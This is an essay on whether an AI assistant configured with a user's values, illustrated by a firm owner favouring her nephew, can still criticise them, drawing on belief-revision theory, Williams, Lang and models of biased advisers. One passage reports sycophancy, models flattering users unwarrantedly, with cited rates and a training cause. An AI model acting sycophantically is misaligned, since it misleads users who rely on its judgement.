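# Can an AI assistant criticise the values its user gave it?

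## What a user sets in an assistant, and what real criticism would require

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in everyday language. The main commercial assistants let users record, for all later conversations, who they are, how they want answers to look, and what they consider true or important. A *value configuration* is the set of values, beliefs and standing instructions that a user writes or selects for an assistant to work from. Configuring an assistant saves repetition and makes its advice fit the user. But people go to an adviser partly to find out where they are wrong, and an adviser who has to start from a client's assumptions may never test them. Can a configured assistant still challenge the values it works from, or can it only reason within them?

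Consider the owner of a family firm, who has told her assistant four things:

- C1: family members come first in promotions.
- C2: the ablest candidate should get the promotion.
- C3: family-led firms do better.
- C4: treat these as settled.

She now asks for help announcing her nephew's promotion. The assistant can write the announcement without comment, or write it and mention that C1 and C2 conflict whenever the most able candidate is not a relative. It can ask what justifies C3. Or it can raise something that none of the four lines covers, such as how a colleague who has waited six years for the post will take the news.

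### The layers behind a reply

Six layers shape what the owner gets back, and she writes only some of them.

| Layer | Who writes it | In the owner's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The provider (the company that makes the model) | How ready the model is to contradict anyone |
| Provider's rules | The provider | Limits and defaults for every conversation |
| System prompt | The operator (a business with a product built on the model), if there is one | Perhaps an order to draft documents and leave staffing decisions alone |
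| Custom instructions | The owner | C1 to C4 |
| Stored memory | Partly the owner, partly the software | Her nephew's name, her complaints about outside managers |
| Current message | The owner | The request for an announcement |

Before anyone opens a conversation, the provider trains the model on examples and ratings until it tends to answer as the company wants. Anthropic, for instance, uses a long statement of intended values and character, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes as crucial to the training process. The user takes no part in this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most end users have little influence over how developers create these systems, and that personalisation gives them some.

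Providers also publish rules, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority. Nobody can override the root level, and only OpenAI sets the system level. Below these are the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last the guidelines, which are weak defaults that context alone can displace. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. Only an explicit instruction displaces a user-level default, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts truthfulness and objectivity in this group. C4 is an explicit instruction, so how much it may switch off is an open question.

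OpenAI rewrote the rules in its Model Spec in October 2026, and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that they are now organised around five underlying values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the ranking of instructions stayed much the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users can still change most of the rules, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow them.

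An operator steers the model with a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's words. Anthropic lists operators, end users and itself as the three parties its Claude models serve. OpenAI calls operators "developers" and ranks them above users. If the owner uses personnel software rather than a general chatbot, the software's maker may have told the model not to discuss the merits of any promotion. She might never know, because users do not normally see the system prompt.

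She writes her own custom instructions, which in ChatGPT can contain anything she wants the model to consider and take effect at once in all chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. C1 to C4 take up only about 130. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends the feature for stable matters such as role, tone and format, with modest examples like being a finance manager or wanting bullet points, but the same box will also accept a doctrine about who deserves promotion. ChatGPT users can also pick a preset personality. The newsletter essay *OpenAI’s Goblins* describes two of these, Efficient, which strips out padding, and Cynical, which points out more readily what could go wrong. Microsoft also offers custom instructions and memory in its Copilot assistant.

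Memory is harder to assign to an author. Its possible sources include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected services such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and the software selects whatever seems relevant to a reply. The user can read and correct a summary, and can sometimes see which sources contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that either may be incomplete. So the model could receive something like C1 that she never typed, assembled from a year of her remarks about cousins and outsiders. OpenAI's revised rules let users ask outright for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from a guess about what they want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

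Inferences about a person's values can also be wrong. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then compared a model's predictions of their values with their own answers to a standard questionnaire. The two agreed moderately well, but the model overestimated how much people cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. An assistant's memory of someone like the owner could therefore understate the value behind C1. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

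The user writes all of the current message and can use it to override some earlier instructions, because under OpenAI's rules a later instruction prevails over an earlier one of equal rank. If she adds "tell me what is wrong with this", that should override C4, provided the product passes both to the model as user instructions. She can also start a temporary chat without memories or custom instructions, but she has to choose this before the conversation begins.

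### Steering a model to one person's values

Custom instructions apply to every chat, whether or not they are relevant to the question. Researchers have been building more precise tools. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) builds on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. The refined version of his theory arranges 19 values, including tradition and achievement, in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict.

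Each user answers a 57-item questionnaire, rating on a scale from 1 to 6 how much a described person resembles them. From the answers comes a score *u* for each value, positive if the person ranks that value above their own average and negative if below. A language model then reads the user's question and gives every value a relevance *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The product of the two decides what counts for this person on this question:

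*s* = *u* × *r*

The prompt includes the two values with the highest *s*, defines them briefly, and tells the model to align its advice with them. It also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores, which the model should give less weight. Two further versions add a stronger influence, either by altering the model's internal activations as it writes or by training a small set of extra weights for each value.

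Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried this on 1,501 dilemmas written by a language model, with 152 value profiles chosen for variety from a representative US sample of 959 people. Replies were closer to the user's priorities when the prompt named only the relevant values than when it gave the whole profile or the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Combining this targeted prompt with the extra weights worked best. Such dilemmas are also common in real use. A quarter of the requests for personal advice in a sample of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, contained a conflict between values.

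An example with invented numbers shows how the procedure might handle the nephew. Suppose the owner scores 1.2 on tradition, 0.9 on caring for those close to her, 0.4 on achievement and −0.7 on concern for equality and justice, and that all four are fully relevant. The prompt tells the model to follow tradition and caring, and to play down equality. It leaves out achievement, the value in the scheme closest to C2, because it names only two values to follow.

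Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they do not aim to maximise agreement with users' decisions, and the distinction is fair. An adviser loyal to tradition might still warn that a resented promotion would damage the family's name. But the selection step removes the conflict between C1 and C2 from the prompt and gives less weight to the value the other candidates would appeal to. Their measure of success also compares the values a reply expresses with the user's profile. A reply that argued for equality would probably lower this owner's score, however good the argument was.

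### Tastes, beliefs and commitments

Yun and colleagues distinguish values (what a person finds important) from beliefs (what a person takes to be true) and preferences (what a person picks over something else). What a user sets in an assistant divides in a similar way into moral commitments, factual beliefs and tastes, and a critic needs to handle each differently.

C3, the claim that family-led firms do better, is a factual belief, so evidence can count against it. A critic would ask what "better" means (profit, survival, staff turnover) and which firms the owner has in mind. If she is thinking of family firms that have lasted three generations, she has left out the ones that failed under family leadership. Even if C3 is true of firms in general, it might not support this particular promotion.

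If she thinks the most able person deserves the post, C2 is a moral commitment, and statistics can't refute it. The critic has to offer reasons instead, such as a case where the principle gives a result she would reject, or another principle of hers that conflicts with it. But if she would drop C2 as soon as it stopped being profitable, it is a belief about profit, and evidence can count for or against it.

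C1 is the awkward one because its wording could express either a taste or a duty, and an assistant would need to ask the user which she means. If she likes working with relatives, she is hardly mistaken about liking it, so a useful challenge would address the downsides of acting on that taste and who bears them. If she believes she has a duty to her family, the downsides alone are a weak objection, because people expect duties to require sacrifices. The critic would have to ask whether that duty extends to jobs that other people have worked for. C1 may also be a *foundational commitment*, a value or belief from which a person derives many others and which they rarely question. If her views on inheritance, board seats and loans to cousins all depend on it, giving it up would affect far more than one promotion.

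A critic who mistakes one kind of line for another will raise the wrong objection or none at all. Treating C3 as a taste would mean politely letting a factual error stand. If the critic treats C1 as a factual error, it will recite company performance figures to a woman who believes she owes her nephew a start in life. C4 is an instruction about the other lines, so it belongs to none of the three kinds. It shields both a checkable claim and a moral principle from criticism.

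### What counts as criticism

*Internal criticism* uses only premises that the person already accepts. If the owner agrees that another candidate is more capable than her nephew, C1 and C2 pick different people, and the assistant can show her this without adding any premises of its own. *External criticism* introduces a value or fact she has not accepted, such as the view that long-serving staff deserve equal consideration, or figures that are evidence against C3.

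OpenAI makes a serious case for restraint with external criticism on moral questions. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. That argument is about obedience, and an assistant can object while still obeying. It can write the announcement, add two sentences of objection, and leave the decision with the owner.

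*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the case does not warrant it. It is sycophantic to call the nephew an outstanding choice with no information about him. Drafting the announcement is not sycophantic, and neither is agreeing with C3 if C3 is true. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how sycophancy increased at OpenAI when the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signal, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting it. Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic found it in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026.

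An assistant can really criticise how its user configured it only if it can find the fault, is inclined to point it out, and is allowed to do so. The user must also consider the criticism.

An assistant needs information as well as attention to find the fault. The owner asked how to announce a decision, and an assistant that stays within that description never considers who else applied. This is called *framing acceptance*, which means answering within the user's description of a problem without questioning its assumptions. Even a model that looks further has little information to work with because, as OpenAI notes, it rarely knows the user's full situation.

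A model's willingness to criticise comes largely from training, although a preset personality or a stored profile may shift it. A model might well be able to spot that C1 and C2 conflict if someone asked, and still warmly congratulate the owner. A more capable model should be better at finding faults, but not necessarily more willing to mention them.

Permission to criticise these values depends on the provider's rules, the operator's prompt and the owner. C4 ("Treat these as settled") could mean that the assistant must never reopen C1 to C3, or only that the owner does not want to argue about them every time she needs a letter.

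Whether an objection gets a hearing depends on the owner. She can skip it, decide that software does not understand family businesses, or rewrite her instructions so that the next reply leaves it out. For the condition to hold, she has to understand the objection and there has to be some chance that it changes her mind, but she does not have to give in.

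## How far criticism can reach from inside the user's own premises

As a matter of logic, neither an AI assistant nor a human adviser can refute a consistent set of premises using only those premises. This limit is narrower in practice, because people accept far more than they write in a settings box, and an assistant can argue from those other premises too.

### The limit and its proof

A *situation* (logicians say "possible world") is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. A set of premises is *consistent* if there is at least one situation in which they are all true. An inference is *valid* if its conclusion is true in every situation in which its premises are all true.

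1. Take any consistent set of premises and pick one of them, *p*.
2. Because the set is consistent, some situation makes every premise true. Call it *w*.
3. In *w*, *p* is true, so its denial, not-*p*, is false.
4. Suppose someone derived not-*p* from the set by valid steps. Valid steps never lead from truths to a falsehood, so not-*p* would have to be true in *w*.
5. But not-*p* is false in *w*, so nobody can derive it.

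The owner of the family firm told her assistant that family members come first in promotions (C1), that the ablest candidate should get the promotion (C2) and that family-led firms do better (C3). These statements would all hold if her relatives were always the ablest candidates and family-led firms outperformed the rest, so no reasoning from them alone can refute any of them. The proof doesn't use C4 because it is a request to treat the other three as settled, not a claim.

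The proof covers only one kind of criticism, deducing that a premise is false. One premise can also be evidence against another without contradicting it. If the owner accepts that two of her cousins' firms have lost money since the cousins took over, C3 could still be true of firms in general, but she has some reason to trust it less. A premise can also lose its support without anyone showing it to be false. Suppose she thinks nobody should believe a claim about business without figures, and admits she has none for C3. It doesn't follow that C3 is false, but by her own standard she should stop relying on it.

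### What a few facts do to the owner's rules

The owner also accepts that there is one post and that her nephew is the only relative who wants it. C1 gives him the job and C2 gives it to the ablest candidate, so both rules can hold only if he is the ablest. Her rules therefore commit her to the view that he is, even if she has never compared him with anyone.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who helped found the study of belief change in the 1970s, distinguished what people are committed to believe from what they actually believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that people are committed to every logical consequence of their beliefs, but typically don't believe all of those consequences. An assistant that points out the owner's commitment about her nephew uses only her own premises, yet may well tell her something new.

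Next the owner admits that the colleague who has waited six years is abler than he is. The claims she accepts can no longer all be true. The conflict depends on every claim in it, so any one of them is refuted by the rest. Given the facts, C1 and C2 refute each other. The assistant can be certain that she has to give up at least one claim, but it can't work out which by logic alone. She could also take back what she said about the colleague, which may be the most tempting option because it lets her keep both rules.

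### Which premise gives way

The standard theory of how to repair such conflicts is known as AGM, after the initials of its authors. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, studied how to remove a statement from a body of beliefs and how to revise the whole to let a new one in. Their theory builds revision out of removal:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K is what the person believes and p is the new belief. She first gives up just enough to stop believing that p is false (÷ ¬p), and then adds p.

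For the owner, p is "the colleague is abler than my nephew", which contradicts the owner's belief that nobody is abler than the nephew. That belief follows from four premises: C1, C2, that there is only one post, and that the nephew is the only relative who wants it. Dropping any one of them would let the owner accept p without contradiction. *Belief Revision*, a paper on the website of the epistemologist John Pollock, points out that logic doesn't determine which one to drop.

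Gärdenfors proposed deciding by *entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The least entrenched beliefs go first. Suppose the owner ranks the plain facts highest, then C1, then C2, and has no other grounds for thinking her nephew the best candidate. The result follows in four steps:

- The belief that nobody is abler than the nephew is only as secure as its weakest support, which is C2.
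- Everything ranked above that belief survives its removal, so C1 and the facts stay.
- If C2 stayed too, together they would bring the unwanted belief back.
- So C2 goes.

The same thing will happen with every later nephew or niece as long as the ranking lasts. The owner can use C2 to choose between two outsiders or between two relatives, but it will never put an outsider ahead of a relative. She may sincerely believe in C2 without noticing this. A critic can point it out and suggest that she write down the rule she really follows, which is that the most able candidate gets the job if no relative wants it.

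AGM is a theory of beliefs, whereas C1 and C2 are rules about what ought to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that AGM grew partly out of work on changes in norms, but those who apply it to norms have had to modify it extensively. The conclusion about C2 depends little on AGM, since a rule that always outranks another takes precedence whenever the two conflict.

Where the ranking comes from matters more. Gärdenfors wanted it to reflect how much beliefs help us understand the world, so that a law of nature would usually outrank a single observation. *Belief Revision* remarks that such orderings could also reflect personal preferences, and the owner probably put C1 above C2 on that basis. AGM applies a ranking without assessing it. In some later models, a belief can move down the ranking while the person still holds it, which changes what happens at the next conflict.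 So a critic who can't refute C1 could still argue that it should rank lower, but would have to find the argument outside the formal theory.

C4 makes things worse. In a model called *screened revision*, a person has core beliefs that nothing can remove, and accepts new information only if it is consistent with them. Suppose C4 puts C1 and C2 in the core, along with the plain facts about the post and who has applied. Then the owner has to reject the news about the colleague, so her refusal to reopen two values leaves her with a false belief about a member of her staff. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Ferme and colleagues, 2001) studies a family of models in which people also reject some new information. As descriptions of people, these models are more realistic than the original theory, in which people always accept new information.

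### Evidence against C3, and the trouble with C1

C3 doesn't contradict itself, so a critic needs facts to challenge it. The assistant could look for a study of profits before and after a firm's head retires, comparing firms where the head's child took over with similar firms that hired an outsider. The figures would be new to the owner, but she presumably accepts financial accounts as a way to settle such questions. She could still object to the sample or argue that her own firm is unusual.

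Whether she gives up C1 when she gives up C3 depends on why she holds C1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob thinks that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to.

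In the same way, two owners could write identical versions of C1 and C3. One puts family first because she thinks family-led firms do better, and the other does so out of loyalty. Evidence that family-led firms do worse would take away the first owner's grounds for C1 but not the second's. The assistant can't tell from the configurations which reason an owner has, so it has to ask.

If the reason is loyalty, C1 does not depend on the other lines. A critic then needs a reason from outside the four lines, though the owner may already accept that reason without ever having written it down.

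### Drawing out premises the user has not written down

In many of Plato's dialogues, Socrates uses people's own answers to refute them. He gets someone to state a claim, gets them to agree to other points that seem obvious, and then shows that these points conflict with the claim. In the *Republic*, for example, he draws from Cephalus the idea that justice means telling the truth and returning what one owes. He then asks about a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and asks for them back. Cephalus agrees that nobody should return them, so the definition fails.

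An assistant can do this too, for example by asking the owner whether a hospital director should make his nephew head surgeon over a better candidate. If she says no, she has accepted a claim that is not in her configuration and is hard to reconcile with C1.

This method shows that a person's answers conflict but not which answer is false, and the person can always take one back. In the *Gorgias*, Polus grants that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it, and Socrates uses this to refute him. Callicles then complains that Polus conceded the point out of embarrassment, and declines to concede it himself. The scholar Gregory Vlastos argued in the 1980s that Socrates can prove someone wrong only if he also makes the strong assumption that anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that entail its denial. If so, nobody with a false moral belief would have consistent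 premises, and internal criticism could in principle correct every moral error. But the assumption is hard to establish. Socrates kept finding contradictions in the people he questioned, which is some evidence for it, but only weak evidence about people he never met.

Some philosophers have proposed a "Socratic AI" that would question users without holding values of its own. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that any questioner could be this neutral, because something has to determine which questions it asks. That seems right, since an assistant that asked the owner only whether her nephew would be grateful would never reach C1.

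John Rawls gave judgements about cases a more systematic role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he describes going back and forth between general principles and considered judgements about particular cases, adjusting either until they fit. He called the result *reflective equilibrium*. A firm enough judgement about a case can overturn a principle, so if the owner is surer about the surgeon than about C1, C1 has to change. She might limit it to family firms, but she would then have to explain why patients deserve the best surgeon while her customers and staff don't deserve the best manager, which she may be able to do.

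Rawls also sets aside judgements that people make when they are upset or stand to gain. The owner has less at stake in the hospital's choice than in her nephew's career, so her verdict on the hospital is more trustworthy than her verdict on her nephew. In wider versions of the method, people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, which means the owner would be hearing external criticism.

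### Drawing on values the user shares with others

Couture (1992), in *Social Criticism After Rawls*, uses reflective equilibrium as a framework for criticising whole societies. Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, also thinks criticism can start from values people already have and still reach far. His "connected critic" argues with fellow members of a society from principles they share. He contrasts this critic with a judge who comes home from the imperial capital and applies principles learned there.

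A connected critic can always hold rulers to their own standards, because rulers have to justify themselves to everyone else and in doing so commit themselves to standards they don't meet. Walzer's example is equality. For the middle-class revolutionaries of eighteenth-century France, it meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. But the word could mean more than that, and later radicals criticised their society for not providing the fuller equality it had promised. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci described such critics as taking what was secondary in an old ideology and making it primary. In belief-revision terms, they change the ranking and keep most of the beliefs. If the owner tells her staff every year that ability is what counts, a connected critic could ask her what they took her to mean, and whether she'd be willing to tell them that C2 never beats C1.

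John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* shows how much can follow from a premise the other side already holds. Locke was writing for Protestants who believed that only sincere faith saves. Force can make people conform outwardly, but it can't make them sincere. So persecution can't save souls, even though its defenders said that was its purpose. Without disputing his readers' theology, Locke combined one of their central beliefs with a point about what force can achieve, and reached a conclusion that went against centuries of practice.

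Walzer notes in a footnote that the smaller and more beleaguered a community is, the less it offers the connected critic, who then has to appeal to a wider tradition around it. A critic of Amish life, for instance, might appeal to Protestantism in general. This limit applies strongly to configured assistants, because a value configuration of four lines is much smaller than any community's creed. But the owner also has a trade, a country and perhaps a religion, and an assistant that can draw on these has far more to work with than one that treats C1 to C4 as a complete description of her.

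Walzer is more suspicious of critics who bring their values from elsewhere. He argues that when such critics want results, they are pushed towards manipulation and compulsion, and he gives the Bolsheviks as an example. This is a good warning about people who might seize a state, but it applies less to an assistant that mentions an unfamiliar consideration and then drafts the letter it was asked for. Walzer also accepts some outside criticism. He thinks a stranger can appeal to a minimal moral code, for instance to condemn human sacrifice, without first converting anyone to a new creed.

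### Whether an outside reason is a reason for the user

Suppose nothing the owner cares about gives weight to long service, but the assistant tells her there is a reason for her to promote the colleague anyway. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), would say this claim is false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if deliberating from their "motivational set" could motivate them to do it. This set includes desires, loyalties, emotional reactions and commitments.

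Williams argues that a reason must be capable of explaining why somebody acts. An external reason, which applies to someone whatever she cares about, can't do this by itself, because she would also have to come to believe in it and be moved by it. Williams sees no way for that change to count as rational unless her deliberation started from something she already cared about, in which case the reason was internal all along. Moving rhetoric might also change her mind, but defenders of external reasons don't have that kind of change in mind.

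Williams illustrates this with Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that the family are bluffing if they say Owen has a reason to enlist and imply that he is irrational to ignore it.

The theory allows more criticism than this example suggests. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol he has mistaken for gin. Likewise, if the owner wants to promote her nephew only because she believes C3, and C3 is false, she lacks the reason she thinks she has. Deliberation can also change what people want. If she pictures the nephew's first year in charge of a team that resents him, she may no longer want to promote him. People can also be unaware of their own motives. Williams deliberately draws no sharp line between rational thought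 and conversion.

An assistant knows only part of what its user cares about. When it mentions long service, it may be appealing to a concern that the owner has never told it about or never noticed in herself. Williams thinks people who talk of reasons in this way are often making "an optimistic internal reason claim", and an assistant can make one in good faith. If she really doesn't care about long service, the assistant can still tell her that passing over the colleague is inconsiderate, as long as it doesn't also accuse her of being irrational.

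Philosophers still argue over whether Williams was right. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* notes that some opponents rely on intuitions about particular cases, which persuade nobody who lacks them. An assistant has the same difficulty when it appeals to a value its user doesn't hold. The paper suggests using internal criticism, by trying to show that the doctrine fails on its own terms. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* argues that readers have widely misunderstood Williams's original argument.

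### A coherent outlook can still be wrong

The owner could answer every question so far. She could say that hospitals are different because lives are at stake, and that she would accept being passed over in another family's firm. She could also drop C2 and tell all applicants about C1 before they join. Another owner could reject C1 and C3 and have an equally coherent outlook. Internal criticism couldn't fault either of them, yet they can't both be right about C3. Moral philosophers dispute whether there is a fact about C1 for one of them to get wrong, but anyone who thinks there is can't treat coherence as proof of having found it.

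According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belief revision theory focuses on consistency rather than truthfulness. The encyclopedia contrasts it with learning theory, which studies strategies for arriving at true beliefs as information comes in.

Lang, who defends AI advisers that each user personalises, raises an uglier version of the problem by imagining one that belongs to a eugenicist. This user sincerely believes that humanity's highest good is to eradicate disability, by coercion if necessary, and the adviser might strengthen his resolve. One suggested remedy is to exclude values far outside present-day moral opinion, much as commercial chatbots refuse some requests. Lang prefers to argue that an adviser which makes people examine themselves will leave them better off, provided that bad values tend not to survive self-examination. The argument depends on this condition, and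 the paper gives little evidence for it. Lang later concedes that such an adviser only tells users what they would tell themselves if they were more like the person they wish to be. Its advice is not evidence about right and wrong unless there are independent reasons to trust the user's values.

### The Anchoring Problem

So far the user's premises have been treated as fixed, but people change their minds. A personalised adviser therefore has to decide whether to follow the values its user holds now or keep to the ones the user started with. Lang calls this the *Anchoring Problem*, and names the first policy "chasing the horizon" and the second "dropping anchor".

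The adviser in Lang's design keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and it gives advice meant to narrow the gap. In the paper's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser appeals to the user's vegetarian ideal, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. The adviser may have misunderstood the user, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the ideal and be making excuses.

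The owner could present her assistant with the same puzzle. Suppose that last year, after a useless cousin lost the firm a contract, she told it that ability must always decide. Now she says that family comes first.

| What may have happened | In the owner's case | What the adviser should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It misunderstood her | She was angry with one cousin and never meant a general rule | Correct its model of her |
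| Her values changed | Years of working with her relatives have changed her mind | Update its model of her |
| She is making excuses | She still thinks ability should decide, but dreads telling her sister | Question the change and explain why |

She might use the same words in all three cases. The standard AGM model of belief revision always accepts new information, so it would adopt every change in her stated values. A model that protects her original values from revision would hold her to them. Lang rejects both as general policies and proposes "co-reasoning", in which user and adviser owe each other reasons. The more abrupt, significant and poorly explained a change is, the more explanation the adviser should ask for. If the matter stays unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are until it learns more, but it can't veto the user's decision.

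This is real but limited criticism. Lang says that users have to justify the claim that their values have changed, but not the new values themselves. So co-reasoning might expose an excuse about the owner's sister, but if the owner has sincerely come round to C1, the adviser should accept it.

Keeping people to their considered values can also go badly wrong. Lang cites Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong and feeling guilty. Lang treats a sense of having betrayed one's integrity as evidence of weak will, so an adviser that relied on this evidence would have urged Huck to turn Jim in. Lang knows this and says that such evidence can be overridden. But readers think Huck's lapse was the best thing about him because they reject slavery, and rejecting slavery was not among the values he would have given an adviser.

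An adviser can also send its user to other people. Responding to the worry that personalised advice confines people to their own opinions, Lang expects that many advisers would do this. If the owner wants to be a fair employer, the most useful advice may be to talk to the colleague. She could come back with new premises that the assistant didn't supply.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues against personalisation in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), on the ground that truth is "asystematic". As Lang explains the argument, values don't form a system that a model could extend to new cases without loss, so a personalised model tries to predict a decision that the user has to make. Lang replies that co-reasoning leaves the decision with the user.

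A second commentary by Queloz, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), makes a political objection that this reply doesn't answer. It argues that personalised advice can turn structural injustices into problems of individual aspiration. In the family firm, the colleague's grievance about how promotions work would become a question of whether the owner is living up to her own ideals. The commentary proposes putting freedom from domination first, keeping an adviser's working norms open to public challenge, and recognising some civic burdens that no user can escape by personalising the adviser.

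## What changes when the user picks the critic

The owner of the family firm can choose how her assistant criticises her as well as the values it starts from. She can make it gentler with a preset personality or a line in her instructions, and if it still annoys her, she can switch to another company's product. But an argument that could change her mind does her no good if she has chosen an assistant that rarely makes it. She can also learn less from the assistant's silence if it rarely objects to anything.

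Economists and political scientists have studied the choice of advisers for decades, often with political leaders in mind. Their models show why it can be rational to pick a like-minded adviser, and what to remember when that adviser says nothing.

### A neutral critic and a friendly one

Suppose the owner plans to promote her nephew and reorganise the sales team under him. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the plan is unsound, meaning she would regret it by her own standards. She can show it to one of two critics. The neutral critic objects to 80% of unsound plans and 20% of sound ones, and the friendly critic objects to 30% of unsound plans and 2% of sound ones. The numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

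Out of 1,000 plans like hers, 300 would be unsound and 700 sound.

| | Neutral critic | Friendly critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects to an unsound plan | 240 | 90 |
| Objects to a sound plan | 140 | 14 |
| Silent about an unsound plan | 60 | 210 |
| Silent about a sound plan | 560 | 686 |
| Chance the plan is unsound after an objection | 240/380, about 63% | 90/104, about 87% |
| Chance the plan is unsound after silence | 60/620, about 10% | 210/896, about 23% |

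The neutral critic objects to 38% of all plans and the friendly critic to about 10%. An objection from the friendly critic is stronger evidence that a plan is flawed, because that critic hardly ever objects to a sound plan. The owner learns little when the friendly critic doesn't object.

### When the friendly critic is the better choice

Advice is useful for a decision only if it could change it. Suppose the owner has already promised her sister that the nephew will get the job. Backing out would be so painful that she would do it only if she thought the plan was at least 75% likely to be unsound. An objection from the neutral critic would put her estimate at 63%, so she would go ahead whatever that critic said. An objection from the friendly critic would put it at 87%, and she would stop. So only the friendly critic is worth asking, even though it misses 70% of unsound plans.

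The political scientist Randall Calvert made the general argument in *The value of biased information* (1985). Calvert shows that, under certain reasonable conditions, a decision maker who wants the best outcome but has only imperfect advice should engage in "selective exposure", favouring sources that lean their way. The result holds even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no value of its own. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy. A biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. For example, if the most hawkish member of a cabinet opposes a war, the president has a strong reason to think again.

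How far this favours the friendly critic depends on how much persuading the owner needs. Let *L* be the cost of going ahead with an unsound plan and *G* the cost of dropping a sound one. If *p* is the chance that the plan is unsound, she should drop it when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

which means when *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). Over 1,000 plans, following the neutral critic saves her 240*L* and costs her 140*G*. Following the friendly critic saves 90*L* and costs 14*G*. The neutral critic is therefore better if 150*L* is more than 126*G*, which works out as a threshold below about 54%. With a threshold between 54% and 87% she does better with the friendly critic, and above 87% neither can stop her. A very cautious owner has the opposite problem. If she goes ahead only when the risk is below 20%, the friendly critic's silence (23%) never reassures her enough, but the neutral critic's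 silence (10%) does.

This argument defends critics who object selectively, but not flatterers. An assistant that objected to 3% of unsound plans and 2% of sound ones would be even more pleasant company than the friendly critic. But an objection from it would raise the chance that a plan is unsound only from 30% to 39%.

Even a good friendly critic has a long-term drawback. Wing Suen's *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) starts, like Calvert, from the observation that only strong evidence can overcome a strong prior belief. People inclined towards one action get little from an adviser who recommends the alternative too readily, so they prefer like-minded advisers who give coarse advice. But these advisers usually tell them to carry on. Suen shows that this can polarise opinion and slow learning, and that the bias can become permanent if information is costly.

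The owner's case shows how this happens without any faulty reasoning. Nine times out of ten, the friendly critic says nothing and her estimate of the risk drops from 30% to 23%. The tenth time, the critic objects and her estimate jumps to 87%. These changes balance out on average, as they should, but most owners who consult a friendly critic about a single plan come away slightly more confident. If their next plan rests on the same beliefs, they will need more persuasion to change their minds, which gives them a reason to choose an even friendlier critic.

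### Mistaking friendly silence for approval

All of this assumes that the owner knows what kind of critic she has. If she treats the friendly critic's silence as if it were the neutral one's, she'll put the risk that a plan is unsound at 10% when it is really 23%. The friendly critic lets 896 of every 1,000 plans pass. The owner would expect about 87 of those to be unsound, but 210 would be. If she insists on a risk below 20%, she would go ahead with all 896, even though the 23% risk exceeds her limit.

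If the neutral critic raises no objection to the plan, the risk falls to about 10%. Bringing it that low with friendly critics would take four of them, all judging the plan independently and raising no objection. Asking the same assistant four times wouldn't count as four critics, because each answer would share the same leanings.

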